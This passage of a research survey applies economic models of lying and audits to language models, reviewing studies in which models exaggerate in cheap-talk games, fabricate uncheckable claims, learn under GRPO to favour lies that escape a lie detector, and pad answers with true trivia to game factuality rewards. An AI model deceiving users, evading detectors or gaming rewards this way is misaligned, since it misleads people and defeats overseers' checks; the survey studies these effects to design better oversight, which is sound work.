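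Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to separate these motives. In one, people drew from an urn with two outcomes, one of which paid more. When the share of high-paying draws rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. If the cost of lying depends only on the claim and the truth, the cost of reporting a low draw as high should be the same in both cases. But a high claim looks less suspicious to others when high draws are common. Suppose 30 percent of people with low draws lie. Liars then make 73 percent of all high claims when 10 percent of draws are high, but only 17 percent when 60 percent are.

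In another experiment, people overreported less when the draw took place on a computer and the experimenters could see the true outcome, even though their identities were hidden and they could not be penalized later for lying. A lying cost that depends only on the claim and the truth does not easily explain this either.

Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. A simple version of their model fits the data with two costs. One is the same for every lie, and the other rises with the probability, given the report, that the person lied. Unlike Kartik's k(m − t)², neither grows with the distance between claim and truth. The fixed cost works like the flat penalty discussed earlier, which can make exact honesty possible. The other cost depends on how other people report, because a high claim looks worse when many of the people who make it are lying.

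In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) had participants draw a number and paid them more for reporting a higher one. Most liars reported the maximum, but some reported a smaller exaggeration. These partial lies were more common when the experimenters could not observe the draw, and when the highest number was rarer. Both results are consistent with people telling smaller lies because they are more believable. When the experimenters could observe the draw, a small lie was as easy to detect as a large one, so liars had less reason to tell one.

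People therefore do limit their exaggeration, but partly because of what an audience would infer from their claims. A developer who penalizes a language model's false answers cannot be sure that training will reproduce this motive.

### Fines and audits

The die experiments leave out inspection on purpose. Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg (1978) included it in an early laboratory simulation of tax returns, varying both the fine and the frequency of audits. They found large fines more effective than frequent audits. Becker's analysis implies that people who dislike risk would respond this way, but the experiment was small and the participants were students.

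*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides much stronger evidence, from an experiment conducted with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Most false claims here are too low, because taxpayers gain by understating income, but the incentives are otherwise the same as for the seller who overstates quality.

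Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, so a taxpayer who misstates them is almost certain to be caught. For much self-employment income, the authority has only the taxpayer's own report. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported and substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, a difference that moral scruples alone would not produce. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most income in Denmark.

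However, people who want to evade tax may be more likely to choose self-employment. The second part of the experiment avoids this problem. The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, both previously audited and unaudited. It told some that they would definitely be audited, and others that half the recipients of their letter would be. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. The effect was larger when an audit was certain than when the chance was half.

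These results support the prediction that raising the chance of detection reduces lying, at least when people hear about it in advance. They also show that taxpayers adjust their reporting item by item, so the same person can report wages accurately but understate cash income. The audits probably underestimate how much cash income goes unreported, because auditors can miss income that leaves no trace.

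### Language models that add their bias to the truth

According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers are still studying whether language models reproduce, amplify or weaken these human habits. The most direct comparison with the theory is *Truthful AI Advisors* (June 2026), in which Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the seller's position. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state (a number between 0 and 1), the bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and the sender's payoff rule, and asked for one short message to a receiver. Lying carried no penalty.

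The researchers originally planned to collect 12,000 messages from four models. They then added more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, for a total of 39,569 calls. They left one model, Llama-3.3-70B, out of the pooled results because 16 percent of its messages broke the required format.

When the bias b was zero, every model stated the truth exactly. When it was positive, the typical message was the truth plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of messages were within 0.002 of that sum. The table shows how much information the messages contained, on a scale from 0 (the receiver learns nothing) to 1 (the receiver can tell which of 20 equal bins contains the state).

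| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The language models overcommunicated even more than the people in Cai and Wang's experiment, and they followed a more consistent rule. If every message had followed that rule exactly, a receiver could have subtracted b and recovered nearly all the information. The decline to 0.815 means that some messages did not follow it. The models behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximize their payoff or told that honesty was important.

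The "receiver" in this study was a statistical procedure that estimated the state from each message after being fitted to other messages from the same model. It could therefore correct for any consistent exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by adding the bias, but being vague would have been worse for them. At b = 0.12, a sender's average loss is 0.0144 if its messages reveal the state, but would be 0.0496 in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium.

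Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it contains. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the models this hint and counted the messages that named a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash named one in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Two other reasoning models did so less often, and the four models without extended reasoning never did. The hint left the sender worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

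The researchers also gave the models a count of intervals that no equilibrium can have, to see whether they were calculating or just following the hint. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. The other models almost never did, so they may have been reproducing a familiar formula or using whatever number they were given.

The study's first analysis missed much of this. Its automated receiver took the first number in each message as a value of the state, so it read "Interval 7" as 7. For GPT-5.5 at the lowest bias, it found two intervals, although 80 percent of the messages stated one of the seven correct intervals. The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages. An experimenter who measures honesty only through a fitted receiver could make the same mistake.

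### Lying cost or credulous listener?

With k = 1, Kartik's model also predicts an offset close to b over most of the scale. But a sender with no lying cost would add exactly b when speaking to a credulous receiver, so we can't tell from the messages alone which explanation is right.

The size of the offset favours the credulous-receiver explanation over a cost of lying. The prompts mentioned no such cost, so it would have to come from the models' earlier training, and it would have to be almost exactly 1 in every model to produce an offset of b each time. A simpler possibility is that the messages are recommendations, since a bare "0.62" could either describe the state or recommend an action. If so, a sender who sends the truth plus the bias is openly asking for the action it prefers, and the message is not a lie in Sobel's sense.

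Changing what the prompt says about the buyer would distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the bias b is 0.12, the message must explicitly state a quality, and the prompt says that the buyer will subtract a fixed discount d from the claim. The optimal exaggeration for a seller with lying cost k is then (b + d)/(1 + k). The table gives the predictions for two prompts and omits qualities near the top of the scale.

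| Explanation for the offset | Buyer takes claims literally (d = 0) | Buyer subtracts 0.12 (d = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| No lying cost, and the sender responds to the buyer | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Lying cost of k = 1, and the sender responds to the buyer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| A fixed habit of adding the bias | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Adding an explicit fine of k(m − t)² to the prompt would be a poor substitute for this test, because two different kinds of sender would both reduce the offset to b/(1 + k). One has no other lying cost and expects a credulous buyer. The other already has a lying cost of 1 and plays Kartik's equilibrium.

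The messages that Hasani Balyani and colleagues released allow a partial check of the two explanations without a new experiment, because the explanations differ near the bottom of the scale. In Kartik's equilibrium with b = 0.12 and k = 1, a seller with goods worth 0.03 adds only about 0.07, while a seller who expects a credulous buyer adds the full 0.12. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's messages and found a slope of about one, but a single line could hide a bend at the very bottom.

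### When deception pays, and when someone can check

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, found that language models were more sensitive to incentives than offsets of this kind might suggest. They had 18 models choose one of two actions and then send a message to another player, without telling them to deceive. In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a model could gain by misreporting its choice.

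Eleven of the models misreported more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. Eleven also misreported more often when the other player had yet to choose than when the message came too late to matter. The highest rates were about 50 percent. At that rate, a message about two possible actions conveys no information, which is the babbling that theory predicts when interests are directly opposed. However, the sensitivity to payoffs remained statistically significant in only four models after a correction for multiple comparisons. The game also has no scale for measuring the size of a lie.

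In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) let the receiver check some claims. Their game, MixTalk, has one language model present a job application, an insurance claim or a used car to another. In the smaller version, the sender knows 12 attributes, each rated from 0 to 4, and may state or omit any. Six of the attributes are verifiable, but the receiver has only two to four checks. The sender gives up some of its payoff for each claim it makes. If a fully reliable check exposes a false claim, the sender loses the entire reward for persuasion in that round.

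This penalty is flat, so the sender has no reason to keep a checkable lie small. The chance of detection also differs between claims, as in the Danish audits. The table shows how five models behaved as senders in the smaller version. The first column of scores is the share of attributes omitted, weighted by importance. The other two measure how far the stated values were from the truth, with the same weights.

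| Sender | Omission | False claims that the receiver could check | False claims that the receiver could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the five models distorted uncheckable attributes more than checkable ones, as the theory suggests, and the difference was clearest in GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 mini did not lie about either kind of attribute but left out half the information. Kimi K2 fabricated often, which worked well here but less well in a version with 24 attributes, where receivers had more checks and caught it more often.

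Mahmud and colleagues then changed how credible the messages were, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and penalties on claims, false claims of both kinds rose sharply. When they instead showed the receiver the true value of any attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating and mentioned only favourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it saw the true values and least accurate when there were no checks or penalties.

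The direction of these changes fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The free-talk version removed both the checks and the charge for making claims, so it does not isolate the effect of detection.

Grossman and Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, which makes the omissions more surprising. Receivers in MixTalk often did not assume the worst. In the larger version, senders left out at least half the information by weight, yet the receivers Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 estimated the missing attributes at about their average values. Some generosity is reasonable, since a sender who has to pay for each claim may stay silent to save money. But when receivers assume the average, senders profit from hiding whatever is worse than average.

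### Payoffs in a prompt and rewards in training

In all these studies of language models, the payoffs are only described in the prompt. The model's weights do not change during play, so a message with a higher payoff does not become more likely next time. Prompted games therefore measure how a trained model responds to a described incentive. They can show whether the model can recognise when a lie would help, which Taylor and Bergen's change in the order of play tests quite well. They also show what the model does by default, including habits from earlier training.

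The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. MixTalk's prompt tells the sender to communicate persuasively and explains the punishment for a caught lie, so some of the fabrication may come from following instructions. In Taylor and Bergen's main game, adding a one-sentence reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced misreporting in eight of the 18 models and eliminated it in GPT-4 Turbo, although the reminder would not affect sellers who respond only to payoffs.

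Training that rewards false answers can make a model give more of them, even if the model would state the truth when a prompt described the same payoffs. A model that fabricates when told to win a game may still have learned in training to be accurate with ordinary users. A developer therefore cannot use the offset of b that Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured to determine how large a penalty on falsehoods needs to be.

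Some researchers have trained senders inside the cheap-talk game itself. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement-learning agents tended to convey less information as the bias grew, so the incentive did shape their behaviour. However, those agents were simple programs whose messages had no meaning before training, so the simulations can measure how much information gets through but not exaggeration.

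## Does training against a lie detector make a model honest?

Cundy and Gleave tested whether models trained against a lie detector would become honest or learn to evade it. They used training rewards, rather than payoffs described in a prompt, and these rewards favoured deceptive answers whenever the detector missed them.

### The set-up

Cundy and Gleave's dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 conversations. In each one, an AI assistant has several pieces of information, including one it has a reason to hide, and a user asks a question that bears on it. Each conversation comes with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Language models wrote the conversations and answers, and were asked for four kinds of deception: omission, fabrication, exaggeration and minimization. Because omission is included, some of the deceptive answers only leave out the damaging fact, even though the paper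 defines a deceptive answer as one that contradicts the facts in the conversation.

Cundy and Gleave used 5 percent of the conversations to train the detector, 5 percent for the final test and the remaining 58,500 to train the policy. They simulated a cheap reviewer, who prefers the deceptive answer, and a careful one, who sees only the answers that the detector flags and prefers the truth. An undetected lie scores 2, the truth scores 1 and a detected lie scores −1. The truth still scores 1 if the detector flags it by mistake, because the careful reviewer recognises it as true.

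By the usual formula for choices between paired answers, an undetected lie then beats the truth 73 percent of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12 percent of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5 percent, but its own formula yields 12.)

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Cundy and Gleave first trained it to imitate the chosen answers, which produced the reference model. They then trained this model further with either DPO or GRPO, the latter using a reward model fitted to the reviewers' choices. The detector scored only the prewritten answers, not what the policy wrote during training. Under GRPO, the reward model was therefore the policy's only source of information about which lies escape detection, and it had to infer this from the reviewers' choices.

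### How often the trained models deceived

Before this training, the model gave deceptive answers 22 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, whose labels matched human labels in 91 of 100 cases. The effect of GRPO depended on the detector's true positive rate. When that rate was below roughly 0.7 to 0.75, the model usually deceived, at rates above 85 percent. With better detectors, it became mostly honest. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports deception rates as low as 7 percent when the detector caught more than three quarters of lies.

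DPO policies changed more gradually. They deceived less than 25 percent of the time at the detection rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. Even with weaker detectors, their deception rate never exceeded 65 percent, according to the FAR.AI summary, and on average it was half the rate under GRPO.

The table shows three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, each on 100 test questions. The third column, calculated from their scoring rule, is the share of training pairs in which the reviewers would choose the deceptive answer.

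| Training method | Lies caught by the detector (percent) | Pairs won by the deceptive answer (percent) | Deceptive answers after training (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57 | 38 | 93 |
| GRPO | 95 | 15 | 8 |
| DPO | 82 | 23 | 15 |

With the 57 percent detector, truthful answers won most of the comparisons, but GRPO still produced a policy that nearly always deceived. DPO stayed closer to the reviewers' average preference. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to each question from the policy, which can then find and repeat the kinds of lie that are rewarded. DPO uses a single fixed pair, which makes it hard to tell what makes a lie win.

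### What simple deterrence predicts

On these scores, an undetected lie gets one point more than the truth, and detection lowers a lie's score by three points. If every lie had the same probability p of being caught, the expected penalty would be 3p, and lying would no longer raise the expected score once p reached 1/3. The reward model learns from reviewers' choices instead of scores, which raises the threshold slightly. Reviewers choose a lie over the truth with probability 0.73(1 − p) + 0.12p, which falls to one half when p is about 0.38.

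A policy that maximised reward and could not influence its risk of being caught should therefore switch from always lying to never lying once the detector catches more than about 33 to 38% of lies. The GRPO policies did switch fairly abruptly, but only when the detector caught about twice that share. Cundy and Gleave give the formula for a lie's average score but do not compare this break-even point with the switch they observed.

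The likely reason for the gap is that p is an average over the prewritten lies, while the policy can move towards lies that carry a lower risk. This explanation is an inference from the published figures, but the detector's scores support it. Almost all the answers from the policy trained with the 57 percent detector scored below the threshold used in training. Lies like these carry almost no risk, so they earn a score close to 2 whatever the value of p.

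How hard such lies are to find depends on p. Suppose some feature of an answer is L times as common among lies that escape as among lies the detector catches. The odds that a lie with that feature escapes are then L(1 − p)/p. A lie beats the truth on average when its odds of escape are better than two to one, so lies with the feature beat the truth on average if L is greater than 2p/(1 − p).

| Share of lies caught | Average score of a lie (truth scores 1) | Escaped lies among 58,500 | How much more common the feature must be among escaped lies |
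|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 39,000 | no difference needed |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 29,250 | 2 times |
| 0.70 | −0.10 | 17,550 | 4.7 times |
| 0.90 | −0.70 | 5,850 | 18 times |
| 0.99 | −0.97 | 585 | 198 times |

At a true positive rate of 0.70, the reward model needs only a moderately informative feature to identify lies that escape detection. At 0.99 it would need a nearly perfect one, and would have to learn it from 585 examples, in more than a quarter of which the reviewers chose the truth anyway. No true positive rate below 1 completely removes the incentive to lie, because a reward model that could identify exactly which lies escape would still reward them. Better detection works here largely by making profitable lies too rare for the reward model to identify.

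If that is right, a better reward model should make the policy less honest, and Cundy and Gleave found that it did. They trained a second reward model on the true scores, which showed which prewritten lies the detector had caught. With this model, the policy switched to honesty at a true positive rate of about 0.75, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary reward model in the same experiment. The 0.6 is lower than the figure in the main results, so the location of the switch is only approximate. In the table's terms, the better reward model could exploit features with L near 6, while the ordinary one needed features with L near 3.

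Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy fully explains the fall in deception. As the true positive rate rose from 0.70 to 0.88, the share of undetected lies that the better reward model recognised fell only from about 55 to 35 percent, but the policy's deception rate fell from about 90 to 25 percent. A modest loss of accuracy could have such a large effect if it determines whether the best available lie still scores higher than the truth, since GRPO shifts the policy towards higher-scoring answers. The experiment does not test this directly.

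The deceptive policy also didn't fully evade the detector. Many of its answers scored below the training threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would still have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend monitoring the trained policy with a method that wasn't used in the labelling.

### The KL penalty as a lying cost

If the reference model is honest, the KL term in GRPO's objective, R − β·KL, penalizes any shift towards lying without fact-checking.

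Suppose the reference model answers a question with an undetectable lie 1 percent of the time and otherwise tells the truth. A policy that always told the lie would have a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(100), or about 4.6. At β = 0.1, the default in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the KL penalty would be 0.46 points, which is less than the one point that the lie gains. If the reference model told the lie only once in a million answers, the penalty for always telling it would be 1.38 points, which is more than the lie gains. The penalty is therefore largest for lies that the reference model rarely tells, which include many of those that a policy might use to evade a detector.

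A policy can mix lies with honest answers. The policy that maximises R − β·KL gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(R/β). In the 1 percent example, this policy lies 99.6 percent of the time at β = 0.1, 60 percent at β = 0.2 and 7 percent at β = 0.5. Fairly small changes in β can therefore turn a mostly honest policy into a mostly deceptive one.

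This penalty also resembles Kartik's lying cost in being flat at its lowest point. Raising the share of lies from 1 to 2 percent adds only 0.0004 to the penalty at β = 0.1, while the expected reward rises by 0.01. So if lies score higher than the truth, the policy always gains from some extra lying, just as Kartik's sellers always gain from some exaggeration. Unlike Kartik's cost, which limits the size of a lie, the KL penalty limits how often the policy departs from what the reference model would have said. If the reference model usually lied, the penalty would discourage the policy from becoming honest.

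Cundy and Gleave varied β, the weight on the KL penalty, with two detectors. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the deception rate fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 91 percent, changing β had much less effect. Lies that escaped the weaker detector earned high reward and were common enough to learn, but a large enough KL penalty kept the policy from learning them. Cundy and Gleave suggest that with the stronger detector, the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to favour them, so the policy had little incentive to lie even when the penalty was weak.

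A developer who relies on the KL penalty therefore has to keep it strong throughout training, which restricts useful changes as well as lies. Cundy and Gleave question whether large developers would accept this, since recent training runs for reasoning models use ever smaller values of β. In their experiment, very small values also made the answers collapse into a single template. Under DPO, β made no significant difference, and with a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies, the deception rate stayed below 10 percent even at very low values of β.

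### Larger models

This method could work better or worse with larger models. Their internal activations separate true answers from false ones more clearly, which helps the detector. But their reward models learn more from few examples, which helps the policy find lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the experiment to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used a close variant of GRPO and adjusted β during training so that every policy ended up about equally far from its reference model. With detectors that caught 99 percent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 percent of answers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14 percent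 in the largest.

The downward trend holds up well for Llama models when the detector catches at least 80 percent of lies, even without the largest model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues had the resources to train only once at each setting. With weaker detectors, the trend depends on that model's single run at each setting. Qwen models showed a clear decline when the detector caught 90 or 99 percent of lies, but none when it caught 70 percent or less.

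To compare all policies on the same basis, the researchers counted a deceptive answer as "undetected" in these figures if it scored below one fixed, high threshold. A detector set to catch 99 percent of lies uses a lower threshold, so it might have flagged some of the answers counted in the 34 and 14 percent.

Even so, simple deterrence predicts no lying at all at a true positive rate of 0.99. Some of the lying that remains probably has nothing to do with incentives. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80 percent of the time and the largest less than 20 percent, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that small models tend to invent things the conversation does not support. A model that invents facts because it cannot keep track of the real ones will not stop when lying is no longer rewarded.

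Across the experiments, policies tended to deceive more when their reward models more strongly preferred undetected lies to honest answers, and when their reference models had already deceived more often. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, the researchers could not tell which effect was larger. With weaker detectors, larger reward models had a stronger preference for undetected lies. Larger models still ended up more honest, apparently because their reference models were more honest to begin with. This result would be expected if the KL penalty acts as a lying cost measured from the reference model, but the evidence is only a correlation. When the detector caught at least 90 percent of lies, training also reduced the larger models' undetected deception below that of their reference models.

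Deception still rose as detection worsened, but more gradually, without the same abrupt switch near 0.7 to 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely causes of the difference are their control of the KL divergence and their shorter training of the reward model. The threshold Cundy and Gleave found is therefore better treated as a property of their set-up than as a safe level for other developers to aim for.

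The two studies also judged answers differently. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a true positive rate of 0.7, the deception rate was 57.5 percent under the first study's judge instructions and 74 percent under the new, stricter ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter judge on 28 of them. Many of these answers played down a problem, left it out or changed the subject. For the original model, the two judges differed by only 6.5 percentage points. Training had evidently moved the policy towards deception without plainly false statements, so counting only outright falsehoods would have missed much of the change.

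### Rejecting every flagged answer

In the original method, the penalty depends on a careful reviewer's verdict as well as the detector's. Both studies also tested a simpler version, which gives every flagged answer a score of −1, true or false. This is the closest of the experiments to a plain penalty for detected falsehoods, but it also penalizes true answers flagged by mistake. If the detector flags a share φ of true answers, they score 1 − 2φ on average, and the threshold for uniform deterrence rises from 1/3 to (1 + 2φ)/3.

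When φ is small, this hardly matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that at true positive rates of 0.9 and above, both versions led to undetected deception in roughly 10 to 20 percent of answers. The modified version did as well as the original even in a harder test, in which the detector caught 99 percent of lies but also flagged about half of true answers. This is probably because, under the formula, the truth then scores 0 on average and a lie scores −0.97, so honesty still has a clear advantage.

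Cundy and Gleave had found that, at high detection rates, one policy trained with the cheaper version became noticeably more deceptive. They suggested that false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector. The larger study did not reproduce this increase in deception. But rejecting true answers does teach the policy to phrase the truth in ways that avoid a flag. Those phrasings may not be the clearest, and neither study measured how useful the honest answers were.

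### Lies unlike those in the detector's training data

A true positive rate measures how well a detector catches the lies in a particular dataset. In most of these experiments, the lies used to train the detector and the policy came from the same dataset. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other datasets and set them to catch 90 percent of the lies in DolusChat, false alarms increased sharply.

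| Detector's training data | True answers flagged, Llama (percent) | True answers flagged, Qwen (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat itself | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Other collections | 3.7 to 14 | 43 to 67 |

Undetected deception stayed at about the same level, so these detectors still promoted honesty, but with much greater drawbacks. A similar problem arose when the detector learned from prewritten answers and the policy learned from data the model generated. In this setup, at high true positive rates, the detector for the 8-billion-parameter model flagged more than half of true answers.

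False alarms matter because the detector is meant to reduce the amount of careful review. Cundy and Gleave give an example in which a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while flagging 5 percent of true answers. Training the detector and reviewing what it flags takes 18,000 careful labels. Using those labels on randomly chosen answers instead would catch only 15 percent of lies. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, a lie would then score about 1.55 on average, which is more than the truth scores, compared with −0.4 with the detector. But if the detector flagged half of true answers, the developer would need 66,600 labels. That many random checks would catch 55 percent of lies, enough to make lies score less than the truth on average, without a detector for the policy to evade.

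Lie detectors can also miss nearly all the lies a model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed the models to deceive, to get examples in the models' own words, but between 4 and 9 percent of the deceptive answers in their test set were given without that instruction. Their detectors separated the instructed lies from true answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9 percent of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. At those rates a lie would score 1.7 or more on average, so the policy would not need to learn to evade the detector.

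The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is faulty, because the spontaneous lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Other work suggests that the problem is wider. Anthropic cites a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues in which detectors failed to generalize from one type of lie to another. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four detectors on 31 open models and found that all four improved with the models' capability when a prompt told the model to lie. But the detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on models they had trained to hold hidden beliefs.

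A high true positive rate on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch a policy's own lies. Deterrence depends on the detection rate for the lies that the policy is most likely to adopt, and a developer can estimate that rate only by looking for deception in the policy's answers after training.

### The size of the lie

Neither study tests whether a penalty keeps exaggeration within bounds, because both treat every answer as either truthful or deceptive. In one DolusChat conversation that Hollinsworth and colleagues reproduce, new irrigation equipment has made a farm 10 percent more efficient, and the deceptive answer claims a gain of almost 50 percent. A false claim of 15 percent would have received the same score, 2 if the detector missed it and −1 if the detector caught it. The scores also have no equivalent of Kartik's bias b, since a larger exaggeration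 earns no more than a smaller one.

The experiments impose a flat penalty, under which the theory predicts a choice between honesty and lying, not a gradual reduction in the size of lies. The sharp switch in Cundy and Gleave's results looks more like such a choice than like the smooth exaggeration in Kartik's model. Size could still have mattered indirectly if large lies were easier to detect, but neither study reports detection rates by size. A direct test would need questions with numerical answers, a reward that rises with the number claimed, and a penalty that rises with that number's distance from the truth. Researchers could then see whether the policy's overstatement settles at a stable amount, and whether that amount shrinks as the penalty becomes steeper.

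## What happens when only some claims can be checked?

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the conversation contained the relevant facts, so a careful reviewer could tell whether a flagged answer was true. Real questions rarely come with those facts. A developer can look up the answers to only some of them, and can sometimes confirm one answer to a question but not its opposite. Since a claim that nobody can check carries no expected penalty, checking only some of a policy's claims may change which claims it makes without making it more honest.

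### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

The simplest case is a question with a known answer, where the developer can check what the model says but not how sure it was. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c/(1 − c) points. An answer that is right with probability q then earns

q − (1 − q) · c/(1 − c)

on average, which is positive exactly when q is above c. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing this rule into the instructions of standard tests for language models. For c = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2.

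Without a penalty, any guess scores better on average than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. With the penalty of 3, the same guess loses almost 3 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), concludes that such tests inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing.

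This rule deters errors and guesses, but it deters only some lies. "I don't know" carries no penalty, even when it is untrue. If c is 0.9, a model that is 85 percent sure does best to say "I don't know", although that answer could be read as "I am not sure enough". The rule does make some lies unprofitable as a side effect. With the penalty of 3, a model that knows the answer scores 4 points less if it states a false one, so it would lie only for a larger reward from elsewhere. This works only for questions that have an answer key.

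A model can also misreport its confidence, which nobody can check from a single answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence as a number. They reward correct answers and subtract a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). For an answer that is right 70 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 0.7 and 0.25 if it states 0.9.

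In general, overstating confidence by δ adds δ² to the average penalty, which is Kartik's squared lying cost with k = 1. The best report is therefore exact only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence. If a reward model also favoured a confident tone, adding 0.2 points per unit of stated confidence, the best report would overstate confidence by 0.1.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

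A biography may contain dozens of claims and has no single right answer. Developers can use a program to split such an answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each one. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), an answer with T claims, F of which have support, earns

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ,

where J is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The first term is roughly the share of claims with support, and the second rewards detail. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and general quality count.

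Under this reward, whether adding a doubtful claim increases the model's score depends on the rest of the answer. A claim with probability q of being supported raises the first term, on average, whenever q is above F/(T + 1). If 8 of 10 claims are supported, another claim needs at least a 73 percent chance of support to raise this term. If only 12 of 28 are supported, 42 percent is enough. The confidence threshold is therefore lowest where the model is least accurate, and the term for detail lowers it further.

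*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead uses an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to pass, gets a reward of 1 about 60 percent of the time. With thirty such claims, that falls to 21 percent. Saying less is always safer, so the method relies on the KL penalty to keep answers informative. The reward also acts like a flat penalty on lying, because after the first false claim in an answer, more false claims don't lower the reward any further.

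In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each reward and tested them on five sets of prompts. Their score, out of 100, combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to what the topic calls for, so unsupported claims and brevity both lower it.

| Model | Before training | Continuous reward | All-or-nothing reward | Training to abstain |
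|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 24.2 |

Only the Llama model improved by much. Scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, which is surprising because the continuous reward uses the same claim-checking program as the score. Training to abstain does badly partly because a refusal contains no supported claims. Luo and colleagues ran all three as baselines for their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning them. Their method teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable steps. Its first stage alone brought the four models' scores to between 63.2 and 73.1.

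### True claims that answer nothing

A model rewarded claim by claim can add claims that are true but useless. When the penalty is the share of claims that fail verification, models may exploit it by shortening their answers or padding them with true trivia, according to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical language model. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, the penalty is 0.2. Adding ten trivial truths lowers it to 0.1 without correcting either false claim.

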